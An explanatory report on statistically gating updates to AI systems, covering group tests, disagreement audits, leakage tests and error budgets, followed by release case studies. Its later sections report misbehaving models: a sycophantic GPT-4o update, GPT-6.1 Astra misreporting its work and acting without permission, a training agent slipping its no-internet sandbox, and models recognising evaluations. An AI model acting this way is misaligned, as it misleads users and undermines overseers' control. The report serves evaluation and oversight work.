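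A test set of 559 conversations, the size of Meituan's, could only establish a limit of 0.54%, or about 5,400 failures a month for the refund assistant. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with nearly 1,000 failures a month. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would have needed about 4,700 trials to claim 0.1%. The team can't keep adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable, because that gives a bad candidate extra chances to pass.

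The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the team rewrites 30 complaints in 100 ways each, it has 3,000 conversations but far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would provide.

For undue refunds, the team can again check only conversations that end in a refund. If those make up 5% of all conversations, a limit of 0.1% overall equals a limit of 2% among refunds. Finding no undue refunds in a random sample of about 150 refunds is enough to establish that the rate is within that limit.

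### Why finding no harm is not enough

Suppose the candidate scores lower than the version in service for one customer group, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the team releases it for that reason, its release rule becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller, because differences are rarely significant in a small test.

Zhang and colleagues compare this rule with a non-inferiority test. D is the measured change in a group's score, σ is the standard error of D, z sets the confidence level, and ε is the margin:

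No detected harm: release if D + zσ ≥ −ε

Non-inferiority: release if D − zσ ≥ −ε

Uncertainty counts in the candidate's favour under the no-detected-harm rule, which has the plus sign, and against it under the non-inferiority rule, which has the minus sign. Suppose a group's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The no-detected-harm rule would release the candidate about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than once in 1,000 times.

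In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 examples per group, a candidate harmed one group by slightly more than the margin allowed. The no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule did so in 2.6%. The usual correction for checking many groups made the no-detected-harm rule worse, because it required stronger evidence of harm in each group. The non-inferiority test doesn't need this correction, since a candidate has to pass in every group, including the one it harms.

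The stricter rule will also reject good candidates if there isn't enough data. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on small models that read handwritten digits, with about 36 examples of each digit, it rejected every candidate, including ones that were more accurate on average than the old model. They haven't tried it on large language models.

The shop would also need a lot of data. Suppose a candidate fixes 4% of a group's conversations and breaks another 4%, so the group's average stays the same. By the standard formula, the team must check about 1,700 conversations from that group to have a 90% chance of showing that the loss is under 2 points, or 17,000 conversations for ten groups. The group would still pass even though the candidate broke 4% of its conversations, which is why the plan has a separate row for negative flips.

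### Checking only the disagreements

Most of those 17,000 checks would be wasted, because when both versions take the same action, they are both right or both wrong. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact to reduce how many answers people have to check.

Let ρ be the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree, and Δ the change in the error rate. Then:

|Δ| ≤ ρ

If the two versions disagree on 0.5% of conversations, the error rate can't rise by more than 0.5 percentage points. A team that allows a 1-point increase could therefore approve the candidate without checking any answers, once it has seen enough traffic to be confident about the disagreement rate.

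If the versions disagree more often, Balachandran's method, DISCERN, picks some of the disagreements at random for people to check. It weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The number of checks grows roughly with ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² when people check random conversations. If the versions disagree on 10% of inputs, DISCERN needs roughly a tenth as many checks.

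Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models. With a 1-point margin, 56% of audits of harmless updates needed no checks. For harmless updates that disagreed with the old model on more than 1% of inputs, the median was 327 checks, compared with 2,906 for random checking. The method detected 98.6% of regressions of at least 2 points within 5,000 inputs and raised no false alarms in the main experiment.

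The experiments also show that an engineer can't judge an update's risk by its type. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision barely affected accuracy, but another way of simplifying them lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

With DISCERN, a team can't use customer complaints to choose which disagreements to check, because the sample would then contain too many failures and the guarantee would no longer hold. Complaints can still supply test cases, but the sample for this estimate has to be random or depend only on what the team knew before the outcome.

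Most of the 785 pairs were simple classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee also applies only when a program can check whether two answers are the same. The shop could rely on it for decisions such as "refund", "refuse" or "hand over", but not for the wording of a reply.

### Declaring in advance where behaviour may change

DISCERN's free approval rarely helps with an update that should change behaviour. If the shop teaches its assistant a new rule for missing parcels, successful training will make the two versions disagree on many of those cases. The shop needs to know whether anything else changed.

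*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a test in which the developer declares, before training, the kinds of input on which the new version may behave differently (the "declared change envelope"). The developer also publishes a fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change it later to match the results. Regulators in the EU and the US already accept some changes that a developer has declared in advance.

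#### Measuring leakage

Leakage, λ, is the share of decisions that change outside the envelope. If m is the share of all inputs inside the envelope, and c is the share of decisions that change there, the total share of changed decisions φ is:

φ = m × c + (1 − m) × λ

One of the experiments trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. Out of every 1,000 test questions, 184 were medical, and the model changed its answer to about 41 of them. It also changed its answer to about 81 of the 816 non-medical questions, a leakage rate of 9.9%. Only about a third of the changed answers were medical.

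A developer could get zero leakage by declaring that everything may change, so the size of the envelope has to appear next to the result.

#### Testing without correct answers

The operator can measure leakage without knowing which decisions were right, by running both versions on real inputs outside the envelope and counting how often their decisions differ.

The paper's one-sided test works like a bet that leakage is below a limit ε, say 2%. The stake starts at 1 and changes after every input, where q is a guess at the true leakage:

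- If the decision changed, multiply the stake by q/ε.
- If it stayed the same, multiply the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − ε).

If the true leakage rate is 2% or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the result as often as it likes and approve the candidate when the stake reaches 20. With a guess of q = 0 and no changed decisions, the stake gets there after 149 inputs, almost exactly the number given by the rule of three. But with that guess, a single changed decision would reduce the stake to zero permanently. Usama and Qadir avoid this by splitting the stake among ten guesses, nine of them above zero, which raises the minimum to 172 inputs.

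An ordinary confidence limit isn't safe to use this way. When the researchers simulated an operator who recalculated one after every five inputs, the operator wrongly approved 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the threshold.

#### What narrow updates changed

The main experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The updates included medical training, legal training and a rule to file science and technology news under business. These three updates each trained a small set of added weights. Only about 7–36% of the decisions they changed were inside the declared scope.

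The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen first. Its last column covers a remedy called anchoring.

| Update | Changed decisions inside the scope | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 33.5% / 25.2% | 9.9% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 5.2% |
| Legal | 24.0% / 22.3% | 9.5% / 15.6% | 2.2% / 3.1% |
| News filing rule | 9.7% / 7.6% | 21.8% / 30.5% | 1.6% / 2.7% |

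Average scores hid many of the changes in individual answers. After Qwen's medical training, its accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers to those questions had switched between right and wrong.

The news rule leaked because the models partly learned to choose option C, which was always "Business" in the training examples. When the researchers shuffled the options, leakage fell to 7.9% and 11.4%, still about ten times the rate of change with no update.

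#### Anchoring to the old version

Anchoring adds a second term to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + β × average KL(old ‖ new)

KL divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's. It is averaged over ordinary prompts with no correct answers attached, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one.

The paper also has a proof of why this should help. If g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its top two options, the decision can change only if the KL divergence on that question is at least g²/2. So a confident decision is hard to change without a large divergence. Across 256 trained variants, leakage and average divergence outside the scope had a rank correlation of 0.94.

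No update in the table passed a 5% leakage test without anchoring. With anchoring and the better value of β for each update, all six passed after 200 to 1,750 inputs. Anchoring preserved the large change in news filing but reduced Qwen's small medical gain. Focal distillation, the remedy from 2020, kept the news rule at a moderate strength and reduced its leakage to about 4.5% on Qwen and 7.5% on Llama, but neither model passed the 5% test. They passed only at a strength that almost completely erased the rule.

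Anchoring didn't always work. Anchored versions of another model, Mistral-7B, usually failed the 5% test, and so did models whose weights were all retrained in large steps. The anchoring prompts also have to resemble the traffic they are meant to protect. After a small Qwen model was trained on maths, 36.3% of its short factual answers changed in substance. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions only reduced this to 29.4%, but adding free-form questions brought it down to 12.3%.

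An update can badly affect one group even when the average effect is low. One anchored update, which taught the models false facts about certain subjects, leaked on average only 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama. But it changed 89–90% of the answers about related subjects that should have stayed the same. The shop should therefore test important groups separately here too.

#### Why open-ended chat could not pass

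Even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch size causes tiny numerical differences. These differences changed fewer than 1% of Qwen's and Llama's decisions on multiple-choice questions, but in a long reply, one different word can alter everything after it.

When the researchers regenerated replies to 2,000 chat prompts with the same model but a different batch size, the substance changed in 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. The researchers used another language model to identify these changes and didn't check its error rate against human judgments. At these rates, neither the original model nor any update could pass a 5% or 10% leakage test on chat.

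The method could still work for the refund assistant's decisions, because a program can compare whether each version looked up the order, which order it refunded and how much it paid. Reviewers would have to judge the wording of its replies.

### Choosing between the three methods

| Method | What it can establish | Answers people must check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' group tests | No named group loses more than the margin | Every test case | Groups nobody named, and flips that cancel out within a group |
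| Balachandran's DISCERN | The error rate rises by less than the margin | Some disagreements, or none if they are rare | Flips that cancel out |
| Usama and Qadir's leakage test | Few decisions change outside the declared scope | None | Whether the changes are good or bad |

The shop could combine them by running the leakage test on everything except missing parcels, then having people check the missing-parcel cases for the intended gain. A low leakage result isn't enough, because the new missing-parcel rule could still be wrong every time. The leakage test also counts improvements in other cases as leakage, so a candidate that fails it may still be worth releasing after people have checked the changes.

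### What offline tests miss

A recorded conversation shows how the customer responded to the old version. If the candidate asks for a photo where the old version paid a refund, the record doesn't contain the customer's answer. From that point, the team needs a simulated or real customer, and simulated customers behave only in the ways their designers thought of.

Offline scores can also rank the worse model higher, as they did with version 12 of Meta's chat model and perhaps with Meituan's first retrained model. Neither company could have found out which model was better by running more of the same offline tests.

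Balachandran also points out that a fixed test set can't reflect current traffic and loses value with repeated use. He proposes testing on live inputs instead, but this has a similar weakness when traffic changes suddenly. In simulated bursts, his 95% intervals missed the true value at some point in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation regularly reduced the misses to 6.5% of the shorter periods between restarts.

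A candidate may also behave differently if it detects it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. The study did not measure whether models behaved better during tests, and newer models may be better at recognising them.

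The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using real conversations, replacing the personal details but keeping the typing errors and irrelevant remarks. It can also compare the candidate's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a shadow run. If the candidate looks up the delivery in 99% of test conversations but only 90% of similar real ones, the team should find out why before any customer sees the candidate's answers.

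## How a series of approved updates can still make a system worse

Each candidate the shop approves becomes the version in service, and next week's candidate is compared with it. If each approved version may be slightly worse than the one before, the losses can add up even when every test result is correct.

A non-inferiority trial checks that a new drug is at most a set amount worse than an existing one. If each drug that passes becomes the comparison for the next trial, the approved drugs can get gradually worse, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the risk is greater for software, because developers can change it quickly and easily. The US Food and Drug Administration was then considering whether to let manufacturers update medical software under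 rules agreed beforehand, which it now allows through predetermined change control plans.

### Twenty small losses

The approval rule in the paper uses several measures at once. For the refund assistant, one could be the share of due refunds it pays, and another the share of undue requests it refuses. With a non-inferiority margin ε, a candidate is acceptable if:

new score ≥ old score − ε on every measure, and new score > old score on at least one

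This is sensible for a single update, because a team may accept a few more wrong refusals in exchange for fewer undue refunds. But suppose the margin is 0.05, and each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other. The next update does the reverse. If both measures start at 0.90, they develop like this:

| Update | Due refunds paid | Undue requests refused | Acceptable against the previous version | Acceptable against the original |
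|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |

Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after 20 updates both are down 0.125. The assistant now wrongly refuses 22.5% of customers who are owed a refund, up from 10%. The rule would even allow both measures to fall by nearly 0.5 over the same 20 updates, if each update lowered one measure by the full 0.05 and barely raised the other.

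A team could propose such updates with good intentions. Feng and colleagues give as examples a manufacturer that wants a simpler or cheaper model and one that repeatedly overfits its training data. They also note that drug companies have sometimes changed products to keep prices high or to make comparison harder for competitors.

### Six approval policies compared

Feng and colleagues simulated six ways of deciding which updates to approve for models that sort cases into two classes. Three were simple: approve everything, test each candidate against the last approved version, or test it against the first. Two used a budget of permitted error, and the sixth never updated. Every test used a margin of 0.05 on sensitivity (the share of positive cases found) and specificity (the share of negative cases correctly dismissed).

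The first number in each table cell is the highest average count of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. A bad approval is an approved version that was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The second number is the final sensitivity.

| Policy | Gradual decline | Ups and downs | Growing training data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 15.00; 0.711 | 3.84; 0.958 | 0; 0.803 |
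| Compare with the last version | 1.18; 0.715 | 0.02; 0.801 | 0.08; 0.956 | 0; 0.802 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.06; 0.779 | 6.30; 0.749 | 0.10; 0.958 | 0; 0.803 |
| Error budget | 0; 0.778 | 0; 0.799 | 0.02; 0.952 | 0; 0.801 |
| Error budget with rewards | 0; 0.777 | 0; 0.799 | 0.04; 0.954 | 0; 0.802 |
| Never update | 0; 0.788 | 0; 0.697 | 0; 0.574 | 0; 0.682 |

The gradual decline scenario used the alternating losses from the example above. Over 200 time steps, comparing each update with the last version led to about nine approvals, which lowered sensitivity and specificity by seven points each. Comparing with the first version prevented most of the decline, and the budget policies typically approved only one update.

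In the second scenario, the candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing candidates with the first version worked badly because that version was so weak that a candidate could undo most of the later progress and still beat it. Comparing them with the last version gave slightly better results than the budget policies because it required less evidence to approve a good candidate.

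Approving every update worked best when the developer kept retraining on more data. Sensitivity averaged 0.922 over the 40 steps, against 0.840 for the policy of comparing each update with the last version and 0.825 for both budget policies. By the end, all five policies that allowed updates were within 0.6 points of each other, so the stricter ones had delayed the improvements but hardly reduced them.

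In the last scenario, candidates were four points better on both measures. Average sensitivity was 0.790 when every candidate was approved, 0.771 when candidates had to beat the last version, and 0.753 to 0.757 with a budget. According to the paper's text, the final versions under two of these policies differed by 4% on average, but its table gives both as 0.802.

The best policy therefore depends on how good the candidates are, which a team doesn't know in advance. In the two scenarios where candidates kept improving, the budgets lowered average sensitivity by between one and two points compared with the simple test against the last version. In the gradual decline scenario, they kept final sensitivity about six points higher.

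### How an error budget works

A long series of tests will probably pass a bad candidate by luck, as in Zhang and colleagues' searches through many candidates. If a team tests one bad candidate a week and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 93%. An error budget limits this risk.

The basic budget policy handles each candidate in these steps:

1. It tests the candidate against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the candidate has to pass against that one too.
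2. It uses only data collected after the developer finished the candidate. The candidate gets several chances as data arrive, usually over five time steps, and the permitted error for its tests is divided among those chances.
3. It charges the permitted error to the budget. The simulations allowed an average of 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 steps.
4. When a test drops out of the window, the policy gets that test's share of the budget back.

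Each candidate tested at an error level of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to the expected number of bad approvals. Four such candidates use up the budget, and a fifth has to wait until the oldest leaves the window. A team that wants to test a candidate every week could use a level of about 0.013 for each test.

Comparing each update with all earlier versions stops small losses from accumulating. As long as the test results are correct, no measure can fall more than one margin below the best level any approved version reached, however many updates follow.

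The second budget policy also rewards progress. It names an approved version as a new benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and worse on none. If b is the number of new benchmarks in the window, the limit becomes:

total permitted error ≤ 0.2 × (1 + b)

Ordinary approvals don't increase the budget, because a developer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each slightly better on a different measure.

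Neither policy protects a system forever. At 0.2 bad approvals per 15 weeks, a year of weekly candidates could produce about 0.7 on average. With an endless window, the policy would use up its budget without regaining any of it, until it could approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy making the decisions in between.

#### Budgets that last a lifetime

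Balachandran sets a lifetime limit on false verdicts by giving each audit a smaller share of the permitted error, in proportion to 1/k² for the kth update. With 5% in total, the first audit gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%, and the sum never exceeds 5%. The number of human checks per audit rises slowly. By the leading term of his formula, the 52nd audit needs roughly three times as many as the first.

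He says this schedule rules out bio-creep, but it only rules out wrong verdicts. A correctly approved version can still be worse than the previous one by less than the margin, so 20 correct approvals with a 1-point margin could together lose almost 20 points. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would prevent this, but it would need more human checks, because people check the cases where two versions disagree, and versions tend to disagree more as more updates separate them. Usama and Qadir also have a lifetime bound, but it limits changed decisions outside the declared scopes, not lost quality.

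Another solution is to hold every version to the same absolute limit. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies this to AI agents that analyse data and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch a product feature. Before each release, the developer's validator simulates new data sets in which the right answer is no. The candidate passes only if the evidence shows that it wrongly answers yes in no more than about 4.5% of cases. Since the hundredth version faces the same limit as the first, small losses can't accumulate past it. Each successive test is allowed a smaller chance of error, which keeps the chance of ever releasing a version over the limit to 0.5%.

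In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, the rate of wrong yes decisions reached 9.8% in drug-comparison studies and 18.3% in product experiments. With validation, neither rate exceeded 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96%, respectively, of the best valid updates' ability to detect real effects. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data the team simulates. The refund shop could simulate any number of undue requests, but it would learn little about tricks its simulator doesn't include.

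### Wearing out a test set

Reusing a test set can also make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Each result gives the team a little information about the test cases, and after enough attempts the team may find a candidate that does well only on those cases. This can happen even if the team learns only whether each candidate passed.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates a developer who deliberately exploits the reuse of test data. The first model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The developer changed the model's weight on an irrelevant variable and, whenever a change passed, pushed the weight further in the same direction. The test set had 100 cases, and each test allowed a 10% error rate.

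At least one inferior model was approved in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the models' AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

#### Fresh data, fewer answers, stricter thresholds

Fresh test data is the simplest remedy. The refund shop's sequestered test group, a tenth of its customers, produces about 23,000 conversations a week. The difficulty is paying reviewers to check them.

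If a team has to reuse a test set, it can report only pass or fail to the developers and tighten the threshold. The threshold has to be much tighter because each result can lead the developers to one of two next candidates, so T tests allow for 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates. For 15 tests, that is 32,767 candidates, and dividing a 10% error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each.

Feng and colleagues found a less wasteful correction, which transfers a passing candidate's share of the permitted error to later tests. It can also use the similarity between successive models, or between the developer's models and a plan submitted in advance. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, an average of two updates were approved when the error was divided equally. Transferring the error raised this to 4.5, and the best method reached 5.5. The final model had an AUC of 0.80, compared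 with 0.75 under equal division. On hospital records, where the models predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure, the methods ranked in the same order but differed less.

Usama and Qadir do a similar calculation for their leakage tests. A team may reuse a shared set of inputs if no training or release decision depended on it. Otherwise, with one candidate per step and the option to keep the old version, the team has to divide the permitted error at step t by 2ᵗ, which is 1,024 at the tenth step.

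#### Choosing and judging on the same cases

The same mistake can occur within a single update if a team tries many candidates on one data set and treats the winner's score as proof of improvement. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this proof fails on five collections of data sets and tasks, including some clinical ones. When a rule accepted any gain on the validation data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

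His remedy is to divide the labelled cases into three parts, choose a candidate using two of them, and test it on the third, repeating the process until each part has been used for testing. The update goes ahead only if a cautious estimate of the combined gain exceeds a margin. This reduced false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. The models were conventional classifiers. Because the method assesses one update at a time, a long series of updates still requires new data.

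### When the customers change

The error-budget policies rely on the assumption that a version that did better last month will do better next month. In a final simulation, Feng, Emerson and Simon let the quality of each version rise and fall over time, with every candidate worse on average than the version in service. The error budget still worked when the candidate and the version in service rose and fell together, but when one rose as the other fell, the policy approved some candidates while they looked good. The system ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 if it had never been updated.

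A policy can cope with changes in performance as long as the ranking of the versions stays the same. For the refund shop, that ranking may change when a delivery strike ends. A version that pays quickly may look better during the strike, when most complaints about missing parcels are true, but a stricter version may be better afterwards.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to make the approval policy adapt. The method runs several policies in parallel, some cautious and some quick to approve updates, and gives more weight to those that have recently performed well. It can also abstain, which for the refund assistant would mean handing a case to a person. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss. If conditions change by only a limited amount at each step, suitable settings keep the method's average loss within a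 chosen margin of that fixed loss.

No fixed policy did best in all four of Feng's simulations. Repeated testing did well when conditions were stable but badly when they changed after each approval, as they might if fraudsters adapted to every new refund assistant. When the adaptive method had 12 policies to choose from, it matched or beat the best fixed policy in every simulation.

Feng then tested the methods on real data. On ten years of intensive-care records, approving every quarterly retraining gave the lowest average loss, and the adaptive method moved towards that policy. Never updating can also be harmful. On Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, the average error of a model that never changed rose steadily from 0.85 to 1.15 stars when predicting ratings. Repeated testing did best on the reviews, and the adaptive method came close. However, the adaptive method needs correct answers for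 a new batch of cases at every step, which would be expensive for the refund shop.

Measuring a loss is harder while conditions are changing. Balachandran notes that an audit then measures the average loss over its whole period, which may differ from the loss today. His regular restarts help with this too, but they require more data.

### Rules for a weekly release

A weekly team might try to prevent bio-creep by using a smaller margin, but this is rarely practical. To keep the total loss below 2 points over 52 releases, it could allow only about 0.04 points per release. Ruling out a 2-point loss in one customer group took about 1,700 checked conversations in the earlier example. By the same formula, ruling out a loss of 0.04 points would take about 4.6 million. These rules are more realistic:

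- Keep every approved version in working order, and don't release a candidate that falls more than one margin below the best approved score on any measure. The limit on total loss follows from arithmetic, provided the tests are right and conditions are stable.
- Set an absolute limit for serious errors, such as undue refunds, and never adjust it to match the latest version. Sun and colleagues prove the lifetime guarantee, and also that an update well within the limit will very probably pass if the team simulates enough data. Only their figures for how much ability the agents kept rest on simulation alone.
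- Judge each candidate on new conversations, which the team didn't use to choose it. This has support from proofs and from tests on real data.
- If the team has to reuse a test set, count every attempt, tell developers only whether the candidate passed, and use a corrected threshold. Proofs support the error control, and the evidence that good updates still get through includes hospital records as well as simulations.
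- Write down an error budget, and pause automatic approvals when it runs out. The method has a proof for stable conditions, but the figures of 0.2 and 15 steps, and the evidence that such a budget costs little, come from simulations alone.
- Rescore the saved versions on recent conversations every month. If their ranking has changed, let people decide on releases until it settles. The evidence for this rule is also simulation alone, and a monthly check is only a reasonable starting point.
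- Schedule a full expert review that doesn't depend on the weekly tests. Feng, Emerson and Simon propose this but didn't test it.

None of these studies followed a commercial language-model product through a year of weekly approvals, so they don't show how common bio-creep is in practice. It isn't inevitable, since the data-analysis agent in *Sports Agent* improved overall across 30 successive versions, even though some versions were worse than the ones before them.

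## Approving, staging and reversing a release

After a candidate passes its tests, someone has to approve it, decide how quickly customers get it, and be ready to withdraw it. OpenAI had procedures for all three steps in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built and reviewed such updates. Its engineers trained a base model on good example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. They tested many small changes separately and combined the promising ones into one candidate.

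This candidate included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

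In OpenAI's review, offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not told them to look for flattery, and none of its release tests measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

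OpenAI released the update on the strength of good metrics, despite a few testers' unease. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

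#### Why the gate let it through

OpenAI separated feedback collection from production changes, with a candidate model, a release gate and an earlier version to return to. However, the gate relied heavily on user approval, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Such a test can show that training has made the model more popular, but a model may be popular because it flatters people.

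Some invented numbers show how little the A/B result could add. Suppose that one candidate in ten is too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering candidates and 10% of the others. Unease then raises the chance that a candidate is flattering from 10% to 40%:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.40

If flattering and ordinary candidates are equally likely to do well in the A/B test, a good result leaves the chance that the candidate is flattering at 40%. If 98% of flattering candidates do well but only 90% of ordinary ones do, a good result raises that chance to 42%. Under these assumptions, most uneasy testers would still be wrong, so their unease would justify a delay and a closer look, but not automatic rejection.

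OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't include a test of the model retrained without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. Still, what happened in this widely used product fits what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for flattery, sometimes offer volunteers an early version, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

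There is public evidence that OpenAI has kept parts of this promise. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists an alignment evaluation that can stop a model before employees start using it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now includes entries for incremental updates, such as an addendum on the GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour.

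### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work.

Jain also described a trade-off between lazy models that give up too easily and models that push through every obstacle and may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, in an interview quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that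 might be unsafe.

OpenAI kept the base model for further training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November.

The new version's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. So even a behaviour that can block a release may get somewhat worse from one release to the next, depending on where the company sets the limit.

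One cancelled release shows that OpenAI's gate can stop a candidate, but not how many bad candidates it misses. The decision to cancel may also have been easier than most because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

### Who decides, and what they write down

At the refund shop, the improvement team builds the candidate and states what it should change. The test team runs the test plan on conversations the builders haven't seen. A named manager who isn't responsible for meeting the release date decides whether to release the candidate, and the safety staff can veto any change that affects payments or customer data. A small shop may have to combine some of these roles, but the person who built a candidate shouldn't approve it.

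OpenAI similarly separates advice from decisions for severe risks such as cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The group can't block a release itself. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

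A formal process helps only with the problems it covers. OpenAI admitted that in 2025 it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the severe risks it was tracking, and the flattering update passed that less rigorous review.

The shop's manager can't release a candidate that has failed any row of the test plan, or one without a working rollback. If a tester thinks something is wrong but can't say what, the release waits for two days while the tester collects examples and a colleague compares answers from both versions without knowing which is which. If they find a pattern, the test team writes a test for it. If they don't, the manager may go ahead but has to record the objection.

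The approval record contains:

- the exact candidate, the version it would replace, and every difference between them
- the feedback and other data used to build it
- the test plan, with its date, and all results, including failed attempts
- any objections, and how the manager answered them
- who built, tested and approved the candidate
- the stages of the release, the rollback triggers, and the version to return to

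Listing every difference is important when a team combines several changes, as OpenAI did. The team has to test the combination, because changes that work well individually may not work well together. If the combination fails, the team can use the list to remove the changes one at a time.

### Approval before training continues

A gate before release comes too late if the candidate can cause harm during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access found a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, triggered a monitoring alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

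Nine days later, OpenAI published guidelines that would require safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's version would apply earlier, before a company starts reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

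The safety case would cover how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains the model and monitors the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains that several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The research managers in charge would be accountable for the safety case and for incident response, and their performance reviews would take both into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

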